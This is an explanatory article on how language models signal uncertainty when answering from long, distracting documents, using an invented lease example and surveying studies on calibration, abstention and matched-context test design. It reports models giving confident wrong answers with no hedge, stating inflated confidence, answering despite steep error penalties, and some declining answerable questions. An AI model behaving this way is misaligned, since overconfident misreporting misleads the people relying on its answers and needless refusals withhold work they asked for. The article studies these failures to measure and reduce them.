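# Language models' expressed uncertainty in long and distracting contexts, and how to tell flagged limits from silent errors

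## Two ways to fail on a long text

Recent language models accept hundreds of pages at once, and people use them to search contracts, patient files and software code for a single fact. When a model fails at this task, it may write that it could not find the answer or is unsure, or it may give a wrong answer in the same wording as a right one. Research on expressed uncertainty in long contexts measures how often each kind of failure occurs and what makes one more likely than the other.

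Take an invented case. A company rents space in a number of buildings and wants to leave one of them, Unit 12. An employee gives a model all 300 pages of the company's leases and asks for the notice period in the lease for Unit 12. That lease requires six months. The lease for Unit 21, further on in the file, requires three. The model might reply in any of these ways:

- "The notice period is six months."
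- "The notice period is three months."
- "I could not find a notice period for Unit 12."
- "It is probably three months, but there are several notice clauses and I am not sure which one applies to Unit 12."

The correct answer is "six months." An unqualified "three months" is a silent error, which is a wrong answer with no sign that it may be wrong. "I could not find" and "probably three months" also fail, since the lease does state the period, but both are flagged limits. A flagged limit is a failure that the reply discloses by declining to answer or by pointing out what is missing or doubtful.

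### What each failure costs

If the employee trusts the unhedged answer of "three months", the company sends its letter three months too late and pays three extra months' rent. The reply gives no reason to check the lease. If the answer is flagged as uncertain, the employee can look up the clause in a few minutes, and the answer also shows where the confusion is.

This argument assumes that people act on flags. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relying on the Unreliable* with 25 people and a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Participants saw a question and the opening words of a model's answer, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. When it was a plain statement with no marker of confidence or doubt, they relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, about as often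 as when the opening expressed certainty. Readers evidently treat the absence of doubt as confidence. The game probably overstates how often flags lead people to check, because participants only had to say they would look the answer up.

Results were more mixed when people had to do the searching themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions, a model's answers (half of them wrong) and a web search tool. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Scores on the reasoning steps made participants search less, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. Scores on single words made them agree with the model more. No type of score reliably improved the accuracy of the final answers. The scores were ordinary model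 output, which is often overconfident about wrong answers, so inaccurate scores may partly explain this result.

Flags also make users less satisfied. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Users' satisfaction followed a different order in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 people rated replies to general-knowledge questions. They were most satisfied with correct answers, next with invented ones and least with refusals, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When a system refused some questions, participants rated its remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. A developer who tunes a model on user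 ratings may therefore be pushing it towards silent errors.

A system can also be too cautious. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares two data-analysis systems on the same set of 80 tasks. One, QueryProof, gave no wrong number on any answerable question, but it declined 12 questions that it could have answered and answered nine that were unanswerable. The other, a larger model without QueryProof's rules, gave four silent wrong answers and answered all 16 ambiguous questions outright.

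Sometimes a model's answer goes to a program instead of a person. A company could, for example, let an agent draft and send the letter for Unit 12. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and search engines. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that one component's overconfident mistakes carry into the later steps. Agents are not good at catching such mistakes. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, compared matched conditions in which a tool returned correct output, an explicit error or a silent one. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem at a rate of 0.58 when the error was explicit and 0.34 when it was silent; for GPT-5.5 the rates were 0.59 and 0.28. Across ten models, task scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 with correct tool output and from 0.28 to 0.40 with silent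 errors. These errors came from tools, not from another model's reading of a long text, but an agent has the same difficulty noticing either kind.

### What the model reads, and when it should decline

The context is all the text a model receives before it replies: instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the model's own earlier output. Researchers measure its length in tokens, the units of text a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. At 500 words per page, the leases come to 150,000 words, or about 200,000 tokens.

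That text can be padding, distractors or misleading passages. Padding has no bearing on the question and only makes the context longer, as a few Victorian novels would if a tester attached them to the lease for Unit 12. A distractor is on the topic of the question and resembles an answer but does not answer it, like the notice clause for Unit 21. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models by a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, makes the same distinction between padding and distractors. One of its questions asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and one of its distractors gives the best advice from a college professor. A misleading passage states a false answer to the question itself, as an old email would if it gave the notice period for Unit 12 as three months.

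Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence, or the model's knowledge, is insufficient. Whether a model should abstain depends on what is in the file. If the lease for Unit 12 is there, "I could not find a notice period" is a false abstention, because the context contains the answer. If the employee forgot to include that lease, the same reply is correct, and "three months" would be a fabrication, which is a specific answer to a question whose answer is not in the context. A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers instead of abstaining. A model can avoid every silent error by answering nothing, so a low error count is hard to interpret without knowing the coverage.

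A model can abstain without saying "I don't know" if it declines to answer, corrects a false premise or asks for missing information. Suppose the employee asks about the lease for Unit 40, which the company never rented. The model should decline or correct the premise, and Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) count both as abstentions in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, their audit of a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested requests for missing information by removing the person or thing each factual question was about, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) asked for clarification or declined on about a third of these questions and answered the rest.

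A negative reply can also be a silent error, even when it looks cautious. "I could not find a notice period" describes the outcome of a search, but "The lease contains no notice period" is a claim about the document and can be false. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose context grows as they work, describes an agent that received 100 items from a product catalogue, none of which met the requirements. The agent mistook them for the full catalogue and concluded that no qualifying product existed.

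### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model can express many degrees of doubt between a flat answer and an abstention. It may hedge with words such as "probably" or "I think", or it may give a number. Stated confidence is the probability or confidence level that a model reports for its own answer when the user asks for one.

Two properties make such a signal useful. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model can have either without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A model that reports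 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but a reader who took the 95% at face value would be badly misled. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore measures the two separately.

Flagging errors requires discrimination, meaning lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, and a well-calibrated model can lack it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time, where only one has confidence that tracks its correctness, so that its errors stand out. But a model with the same accuracy that attached 90% confidence to every answer would be just as well calibrated and would flag nothing. Similarly, a model that hedges every sentence helps readers find its errors no more than one that never hedges.

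A model's expressed confidence can be very poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, even on short questions. In the audit by Pandey and colleagues, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged about 99% on factual questions, most of which it got wrong. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right one had the higher stated confidence 47% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Among the confident answers, a classifier that used 15 features visible to the user, including length, readability and hedging, reached only 55% on the same measure. This was one model of about 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested are mostly far larger, and their unprompted hedges scored 56%. Three quarters of their wrong answers had no hedge.

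### What added text should do to confidence

Adding irrelevant text to a model's context should not change its confidence in an answer, provided it uses the relevant evidence equally well. If the lease for Unit 12 requires six months' notice, adding a novel to the file gives no evidence about the notice period. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 lease questions correctly both with and without such padding. Confidence of 90% would then be right in both conditions, and a drop to 60% with padding would make the model underconfident.

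The proviso often fails. Padding can make a model overlook a clause, and a distractor can draw it to the wrong one. If accuracy falls, confidence should fall too. A model that now gets only 70 of the 100 questions right should have an average confidence of about 70%, and the drop should be mainly on the 30 wrong answers. If it instead lowers its confidence by ten points on every answer, the average moves in the right direction, but the employee still can't tell which answers to check.

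A model should abstain when the evidence is missing, however long the text is. If the lease for Unit 12 is not in the file, the model cannot get its notice period from the other documents. Absence is harder to establish in a longer file, since the model has to rule out 300 pages instead of three, but a model that has not ruled them out can still say that it did not find the clause.

These three expectations are the standard for judging the test results. Whether a confidence score meets them depends on what happened to accuracy. Confidence that stays steady under padding is correct if accuracy also held, but it is a warning sign if accuracy fell. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to use a matched design, asking the same questions in several contexts so that only the context differs.

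A model may not meet these expectations. It produces expressions of doubt the same way it produces the rest of its text, and training shapes both. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing because they give no credit for abstaining. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found in *Reasoning Shift* that padding raised a model's stated confidence in reasoning that had not changed.

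There is good evidence that language models of mid-2025 failed more often as their context grew. When Chroma kept the task the same and lengthened only the surrounding text, accuracy fell. With four distractors in the text, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain and state that they found no answer, while OpenAI's GPT models of the time often gave confident wrong answers. Both model families have since had several successors, and a comparison between families doesn't show whether the proportion of flagged limits to silent errors changes within a single model as its context gets longer. A longer text may also produce more of both.

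## Building a comparison in which only the context changes

Many published comparisons of short and long texts ask different questions at each length, so they don't isolate the effect of length. Suppose one employee asks for the notice period in a three-page lease, and another asks how many of the company's 40 leases end before 2028. The model will probably get the second question wrong more often, but that may have little to do with the length of the file, since the model also has to find 40 dates and count. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, criticised earlier long-text tests for changing length and task together.

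It is still common to compare scores on different questions at different lengths. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. On LongBench, a collection of questions about long documents, Jev scored 93.5% where the text had 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% where it had about 20,000. The questions were different, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point gap comes from length. Accuracy also fell with length on BABILong and a version of NoLiMa, two tests in which the tester sets the length directly, and this is better evidence that length matters.

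Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, estimated how much the other differences between questions matter. They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured three properties of each:

- Scope is the share of the text that serves as evidence for the answer.
- Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if the evidence forms a single block and 1 if it stretches from the beginning of the text to the end.
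- Depth is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Looking up two dates and comparing them has a depth of two.

Qin and colleagues then estimated how the scores of four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed when one property rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its task and the others stayed the same. Scores fell by 2.1 points for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. Extra length lowered scores more when the evidence was widely spread (2.0 points) than when it was close together (1.1). These effects are small, but if the long documents in a test also need more evidence and more steps, the effects add up and the tester attributes the whole drop to length. The researchers had to separate the effects statistically because they were comparing existing questions. They suggest experiments that change the surrounding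 text but keep the evidence and reasoning the same.

### One question, twelve files

In a matched design, the tester starts with a question and the passage that answers it, and gives the model the passage alone to confirm that it can do the task. The tester then changes one feature of the context at a time. Levy and colleagues set three conditions for testing length this way: the evidence stays the same at every length, the added text does not interfere with it, and the tester controls its position. They wrote 300 true-or-false items, each depending on two facts in separate paragraphs, and made versions of about 250 to 3,000 tokens.

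For the lease example, a tester could write 100 two-page lease excerpts, each with one notice clause and a question about it. Each question then appears in files of 5,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. At each length, the notice clause is either present or replaced by a parking clause of the same length, and the file contains either padding alone or padding plus three notice clauses for other units. These combinations make 12 files per question, or 1,200 prompts in all.

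| Files to compare | What differs | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 200,000 tokens; answer present, padding only | Amount of padding | Effect of length on accuracy and on the share of failures the model flags |
| With and without distractors; same length, answer present | Three clauses | Whether similar clauses draw the model to a wrong answer |
| Answer present and absent; same length, padding only | One clause | Whether "I could not find it" depends on the clause being missing |
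| With and without distractors; same length, answer absent | Three clauses | Whether the model gives another unit's notice period as the answer |
| Effect of distractors at 5,000 tokens and at 200,000 | Length and distractors | Whether distractors do more harm in a longer file |

The files without an answer are needed to interpret the results from the others. Suppose a model replies "I could not find it" to 30 of the 100 questions in the longest files when the clause is there, and to 35 of 100 when it is missing. Its caution then barely depends on whether the clause is there, though the first result alone might have looked reasonable.

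Adding distractors makes a file longer, so the tester should remove an equal amount of padding to keep its length the same. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), going from 4 answer options to 100 made the prompt much longer as well as the choice harder. The researchers therefore padded the questions to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, at least about as long as the prompts with the most options. Gemini models and A.X-4.0 stayed fairly stable under padding, so most of their decline as options were added came from choosing among many similar options. Some other models were sensitive to the kind of padding.

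Position is harder to hold constant. A clause in the middle of a 5,000-token file is about 2,500 tokens from a question at the end, but in a 200,000-token file it is about 100,000 tokens away. Only a clause at the very end can keep both its relative position and its distance from the question as the file grows. The practical solution is to try several positions and use the same ones at every length. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed the evidence for a claim at 11 points in texts of four lengths, which gave 44 combinations for each model. Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end than in between.

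### Checks before trusting the result

A model may answer from memory without using the file, so the tester also needs a run with no documents. Bernardelle and colleagues asked five open-weight models to judge claims as supported or refuted, first with the claim alone and then with the evidence. Llama-3.1-70B was right about 83% of the climate claims without evidence and 84% with it, so a tester can learn very little from a correct answer on those claims about whether the model read the evidence. On a different set of claims, evidence raised the same model's accuracy from 62% to 82%, so that set is much more useful for testing whether a model reads the evidence.

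A model cannot remember the notice period in an invented lease, but it can guess. If 30 of the 100 leases use three months, a common notice period, a model that always answers "three months" will get 30 right. The run with no documents reveals such correct guesses. The tester can then use less predictable periods, or drop the questions that a model answers correctly without the documents, as Qin and colleagues did with a screening model.

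The padding must not contain an answer. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, rejected any added segment that contained the correct answer's wording. That is a sensible first step, but it would miss "half a year" when the answer is "six months", and it would not catch a passage that supports a different answer. Levy and colleagues excluded paragraphs that mentioned anyone or anything named in the evidence, which also guards against contradictions. A leftover answer is especially damaging in files meant to have no answer, because the tester would then record a correct reply as a fabrication.

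The tester also has to check that the model received the whole file. Some software drops part of an input that is too long, and if the notice clause was in that part, "I could not find it" is the right reply. Comparing the token count that the service reports with the length of the file will usually show whether anything was dropped. Replies can be cut off too. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested open-weight models on generated business documents and counted replies that reached the maximum length, usually because the model had started repeating itself. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B reached that limit on 14% of questions with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. Such replies are neither flagged limits nor silent errors, so they belong in a separate count.

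Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature zero. Roig ran each setting eight times, and one Qwen3 model still had a fabrication rate of 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware, both at temperature zero. A difference of two points between a short file and a long one could therefore be noise. Differences between setups can be even larger. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated about twice as often on one type of hardware as on another at 32,000 tokens, and Roig suspects that different versions of the serving software were responsible. All lengths should therefore be tested on the same hardware and software.

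Finally, the same models have to appear at every length. Roig tested 35 models at 32,000 tokens but only 11 at 200,000, since the others did not support texts that long. Roig correctly reports the decline for those 11 models, whose average accuracy fell 24 points, from 85% on the short texts to 61% on the long ones. Comparing the 11 models' long-text average with the 74% that all 35 averaged on the short texts would have shown a drop of only 13 points, because the 11 were better than average.

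### Documents made from invented facts

Testers can be sure of what a file contains much more easily if they invent the facts. Roig's documents came from RIKER, a generator described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). Test makers usually start with documents and have people look for the answers, but RIKER starts with a database of invented landlords, tenants, rents and dates, which also records the clauses that each lease lacks. Templates then turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations with varied wording and order, without a language model writing any of the text. The people and properties are consistent across documents, so the agent who arranged a lease also appears in the sales report about it.

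The questions and the answer key come from the same database. RIKER can include questions about a person or company that it has left out of every document, or about a clause that a particular lease lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right reply to either kind of question is "unknown" or "not applicable". With real documents, someone would have to read all 300 pages to be certain that this reply was right.

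A tester can also generate new documents whenever the old ones might be in a model's training data. To see whether new documents change the results, Roig made four sets of 128,000-token files with different names, dates and figures and ran four models on all of them. The accuracy of the two best models varied by 1.5 points across the sets, and the weakest model's accuracy varied by 6.1.

The disadvantage is that template documents are too tidy. Roig acknowledges that they have no scanning errors, inconsistent formatting or contradictions between sources. Real leases have amendments and badly drafted clauses, and lawyers may disagree about what the notice period is. A careful model should hedge in such cases, but RIKER's files have few of them, so RIKER is a poor test of how a model handles ambiguity. Roig claims only that a system which can't find facts in these documents will fail on real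 ones.

Artificial documents are probably better than real ones for telling fabrications from correct answers, even though they are less realistic, because the tester knows exactly what they leave out. A tester who misses a clause in a long real document will mark correct replies that mention it as fabrications. Testers could then use a smaller set of real documents, checked by hand, to see whether the results carry over.

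RIKER's published tests vary more than context length. In the 2025 study, the 32,000-token file had 10 leases and 110 questions, while the 200,000-token file had 60 leases and 525 questions. Adding up a landlord's rents can take more work in the larger file, and there are more similar leases to confuse. Only about 11 of the 110 questions on the shortest file asked about absent facts, and Roig suspects that this small number is why one model's fabrication rate was oddly high there. Repeating those questions eight times does not make the sample of questions any larger. A tester could use the generator to produce a matched set by keeping the same 10 leases and questions and enlarging the file with unrelated documents.

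### What length does to accuracy

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68% as the input grew to 3,000 tokens, or about five pages. In most models, passages from unrelated books lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions of the same kind, so irrelevant text is not always easy to ignore. Accuracy also fell when the added text was only copies of the evidence. These models are long out of date. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), reasoning training has since raised the Phi models' scores on the same test above GPT-4o's.

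A model could do worse in a long text because it fails to find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence but fails to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They put the evidence at the beginning, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on those problems was 24% lower.

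The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then blocked the models from attending to the padding, which left only the greater distance between evidence and question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 86% to 67%, and Mistral-7B's from 65% to 49%. Distance was not the whole explanation, because accuracy also dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the researchers put the blank spaces first and the evidence right next to the question.

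This is strong evidence that length alone can harm small models, though it doesn't quite prove that they had retrieved all the relevant information when they failed. A model that can recite a passage on request may still overlook part of it while solving a problem. In the test with blank spaces, length harmed larger models less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 on the mathematics, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on the mathematics. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on these models, because the models sometimes refused to recite.

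Dhara and Sheth found that the effect of text length depended on the task. They asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini the same 200 questions from each of two collections, in texts of 256 to 2,048 tokens. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a single passage, GPT-4.1's score fell from 63.5% to 57.0% as the texts got longer. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from different documents, it fell from 57.5% to 30.5%. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 2.5 points on SQuAD and 24.5 points on HotpotQA.

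The HotpotQA result is unclear because Dhara and Sheth kept only a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer. When a question needed two documents, the second may have been outside that window. Some questions may therefore have lacked part of their evidence at every length, which would also help explain the low score in the shortest text. And 2,048 tokens is only about three pages, so we can't infer much from either result about a 300-page file.

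All of these experiments measured accuracy, which does not distinguish a flagged limit from a silent error. Levy and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong, and Bernardelle and colleagues gave their models only two labels, with no option for insufficient evidence. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model had to work out a sum from a few short equations in a prompt with 25,000 blank spaces. It restated the equations correctly, worked out that one variable was 100, and then said it could not finish without knowing that variable. A user could have spotted the problem with this false abstention from the reply, but it received the same score as a confident wrong number.

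## Choosing which signal of uncertainty to read

To tell a flagged limit from a silent error, a tester needs to measure both the uncertainty and the accuracy of each reply. Six signals of uncertainty are common, and they differ in the resources and access they require and in what they measure.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Access needed | Extra cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted hedges | Rate the wording of the reply | The text | A human rater or a judging model | Doubt that the user can see |
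| Stated confidence | Ask for a number or a label | Permission to send questions | A few tokens | The confidence the model reports |
| Choice to abstain | Allow the model to decline | Permission to send questions | Almost none | Whether the model gives an answer under those instructions |
| Token probabilities | Read the probability of the answer's tokens, or of "True" when the model judges its own answer | A service that returns probabilities, or the model's files | None for the answer, one short reply for "True" | How strongly the model favours that wording or verdict |
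| Classifier on activations | Train it on the model's internal values for answers already marked right or wrong | The model's files | Marked examples, then very little | Whatever separated right from wrong answers in training |
| Agreement among samples | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Permission to send questions | One full reply per sample | How much the answer varies |

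A failure counts as a flagged limit only if the model hedges, abstains or shows low confidence in its reply. If a model wrongly replies "three months" and a classifier rates that answer as doubtful, the employee still receives a silent error unless the software displays a warning. The hidden signals are useful for finding out whether such a warning is possible.

Most studies score a signal by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means the signal ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

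Nearly all the scores below come from short questions with no file attached. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) found only a few studies of uncertainty in answers drawn from a supplied text. A tester can use the scores to choose which signals to try on long files, but should measure those signals again at each length.

### Hedges in the reply

A tester can rate hedges by hand or with a second model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt for having a second model score, from 0 to 100, how likely a statement is to be true given its hedging words. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, "almost certain" consistently scored higher than "unlikely". Such scores are approximate because people differ widely in how they read the same hedge, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out.

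In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two people rated answers to 142 factual questions, counting an answer as hedged if it used words such as "I think" or "might". Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, with a range from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The hedges had an AUROC of only 0.56. The reported share of wrong answers without a hedge may be slightly too high, since the raters grouped answers that used "likely" or "generally" with plain statements.

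Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is a good reason to check an answer. But when a question left out the person or thing it was about and a model guessed anyway, only 27 of the 471 answers included the assumption or mentioned the missing information.

The number of hedges in a reply can also reflect its length. Long solutions contain more words of every kind, and models tend to write more on problems they get wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the solutions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to 500 mathematics problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. A tester who sees more hedges in replies to a longer file should therefore check whether the replies also got longer.

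### Stated confidence

Asking for a number is the easiest way to get a confidence score from a model that rarely hedges, but the result depends on how the tester asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models' confidence on the same questions in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. If all three measured the same thing, they would rank the questions similarly. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and slightly negative between numbers and passing. The numbers also varied little, with 87% of them at 90 or higher.

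Larger models give more useful confidence numbers, but these may not estimate correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. These prompts did not mention abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted this choice considerably better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The numerical ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68.

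This could simply be because the model withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Its confidence would then predict abstention almost perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the model's token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly measure how willing a model is to commit to its answer. Four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, showed the same general pattern.

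Comparing short and long files requires asking the confidence question in the same words throughout. Checking the spread of the scores before computing anything also helps. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, which leaves too little variation for any analysis to show much.

### The choice to abstain

Whether a model should decline to answer depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining earns nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which is better than declining only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to about 91% with a penalty of 10 and about 99% with a penalty of 100.

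In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval around this rule. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

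The models' stated confidence stayed about the same at every penalty, as it should, because a penalty does not make an answer any less likely to be right. But how often they abstained barely changed either, and they still answered almost everything when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for a right answer. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

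The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, declining for the model whenever its stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's average score by 0.31 to 0.69 points after division by 1 + λ. But all ten scores remained below zero, which is what a program that declined every question would have scored. The models answered far too often, and their stated confidence was too high for the threshold to correct this fully.

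The Qwen2.5 models in the study by Ghosh and colleagues instead passed too often. They lost two points for a wrong answer, so they should have answered whenever their confidence was above 67%. But they passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. In Kumaran's experiment, where models decided in a separate step whether to withhold their answers, the share withheld ranged from 6% to 83%. Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

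Stated confidence and the decision to answer therefore can't substitute for each other, and a tester should measure them in separate runs. In one, the model may decline to answer and is told the penalty for an error. In the other, it has to answer and then report its confidence. If a long file lowers the model's stated confidence but not how often it chooses to answer, its silent errors may be as common as before.

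### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some services return these probabilities with the reply. The tester can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This requires no extra queries, but it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. For example, a model that is equally likely to write "six months" or "half a year" splits the probability between them, although both are right.

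Another method avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "True". *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does the same for computer programs, using the probability of "Yes". The method requires no labelled examples. But if the answer is about a long file, the file must be in the model's context again when it judges the answer. Otherwise the model can only judge whether the answer sounds plausible.

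*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 11 models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o. On science questions, the average AUROC was 0.68 for the probability of the answer's tokens, 0.73 for the probability of "True" and 0.64 for stated confidence. On questions about people and things of varying fame, the scores were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.66, in the same order. Kumaran also found that token probabilities worked better than stated confidence, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80.

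*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions and shows that the better signal can depend on how one measures it, even for identical answers. For instance, one of the studies that favoured stated confidence compared calibration. Discrimination matters more for finding silent errors, and token probabilities have a better record on that measure.

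Reasoning models are an exception, because their reasoning has often settled the answer before they write it. The written answer then has a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and trained a formula to combine six signals. For the 8B model, a higher answer probability raised the formula's estimate that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. Switching reasoning on did not reverse the effect for the 32B model, so a tester has to check each model and setting separately.

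Access often determines which signal to use. Many widely used models do not provide token probabilities, and open-weight models may not either when someone else runs them. The cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty probability fields on every call.

### Classifiers trained on activations

A tester who has a model's files can record its activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. The tester can then train a small classifier, or probe, on the activations from already graded answers to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, a probe using the activations at the end of the answer had the highest AUROC of the ten methods, 0.75 on the science questions and 0.88 on the questions about people and things.

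A probe may score highly by recognising hard questions, without detecting mistakes in the answers. Another probe in the same comparison reached 0.82 on the second set from the question alone, before the model had written anything. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, activations added little information beyond question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions, though they helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

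In tests of context length, a score that depends only on the question can't change as the file grows, even if the model starts to pick the wrong clause. A tester using a matched design can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question in different files. For example, if the model correctly answers "six months" from the short file but wrongly answers "three months" from the long one, a useful probe should rank the first answer higher.

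A probe that detects a problem in the context may not predict whether that problem will affect the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models chains of arithmetic in which an earlier step had a wrong result. Probes detected the faulty step with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the model would get the final answer wrong. If the same holds for documents, a probe might detect that an old email contradicts the lease but fail to predict whether the model will repeat the email's claim.

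### Agreement among repeated samples

The remaining signal requires no special access. The tester asks the same question several times with the temperature above zero and groups the answers by meaning, so that "six months" and "half a year" count as the same. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary. The drawback is that ten samples on the 200,000-token lease file require 2 million tokens of input, unless the service can reuse its processing of the file.

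In Pandey and colleagues' audit of Apple's on-device model, confident answers looked almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Agreement among five samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence or reply length, which take less compute. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence. Reply length did fairly well on the mathematics, at 0.68, but was at chance on the trivia.

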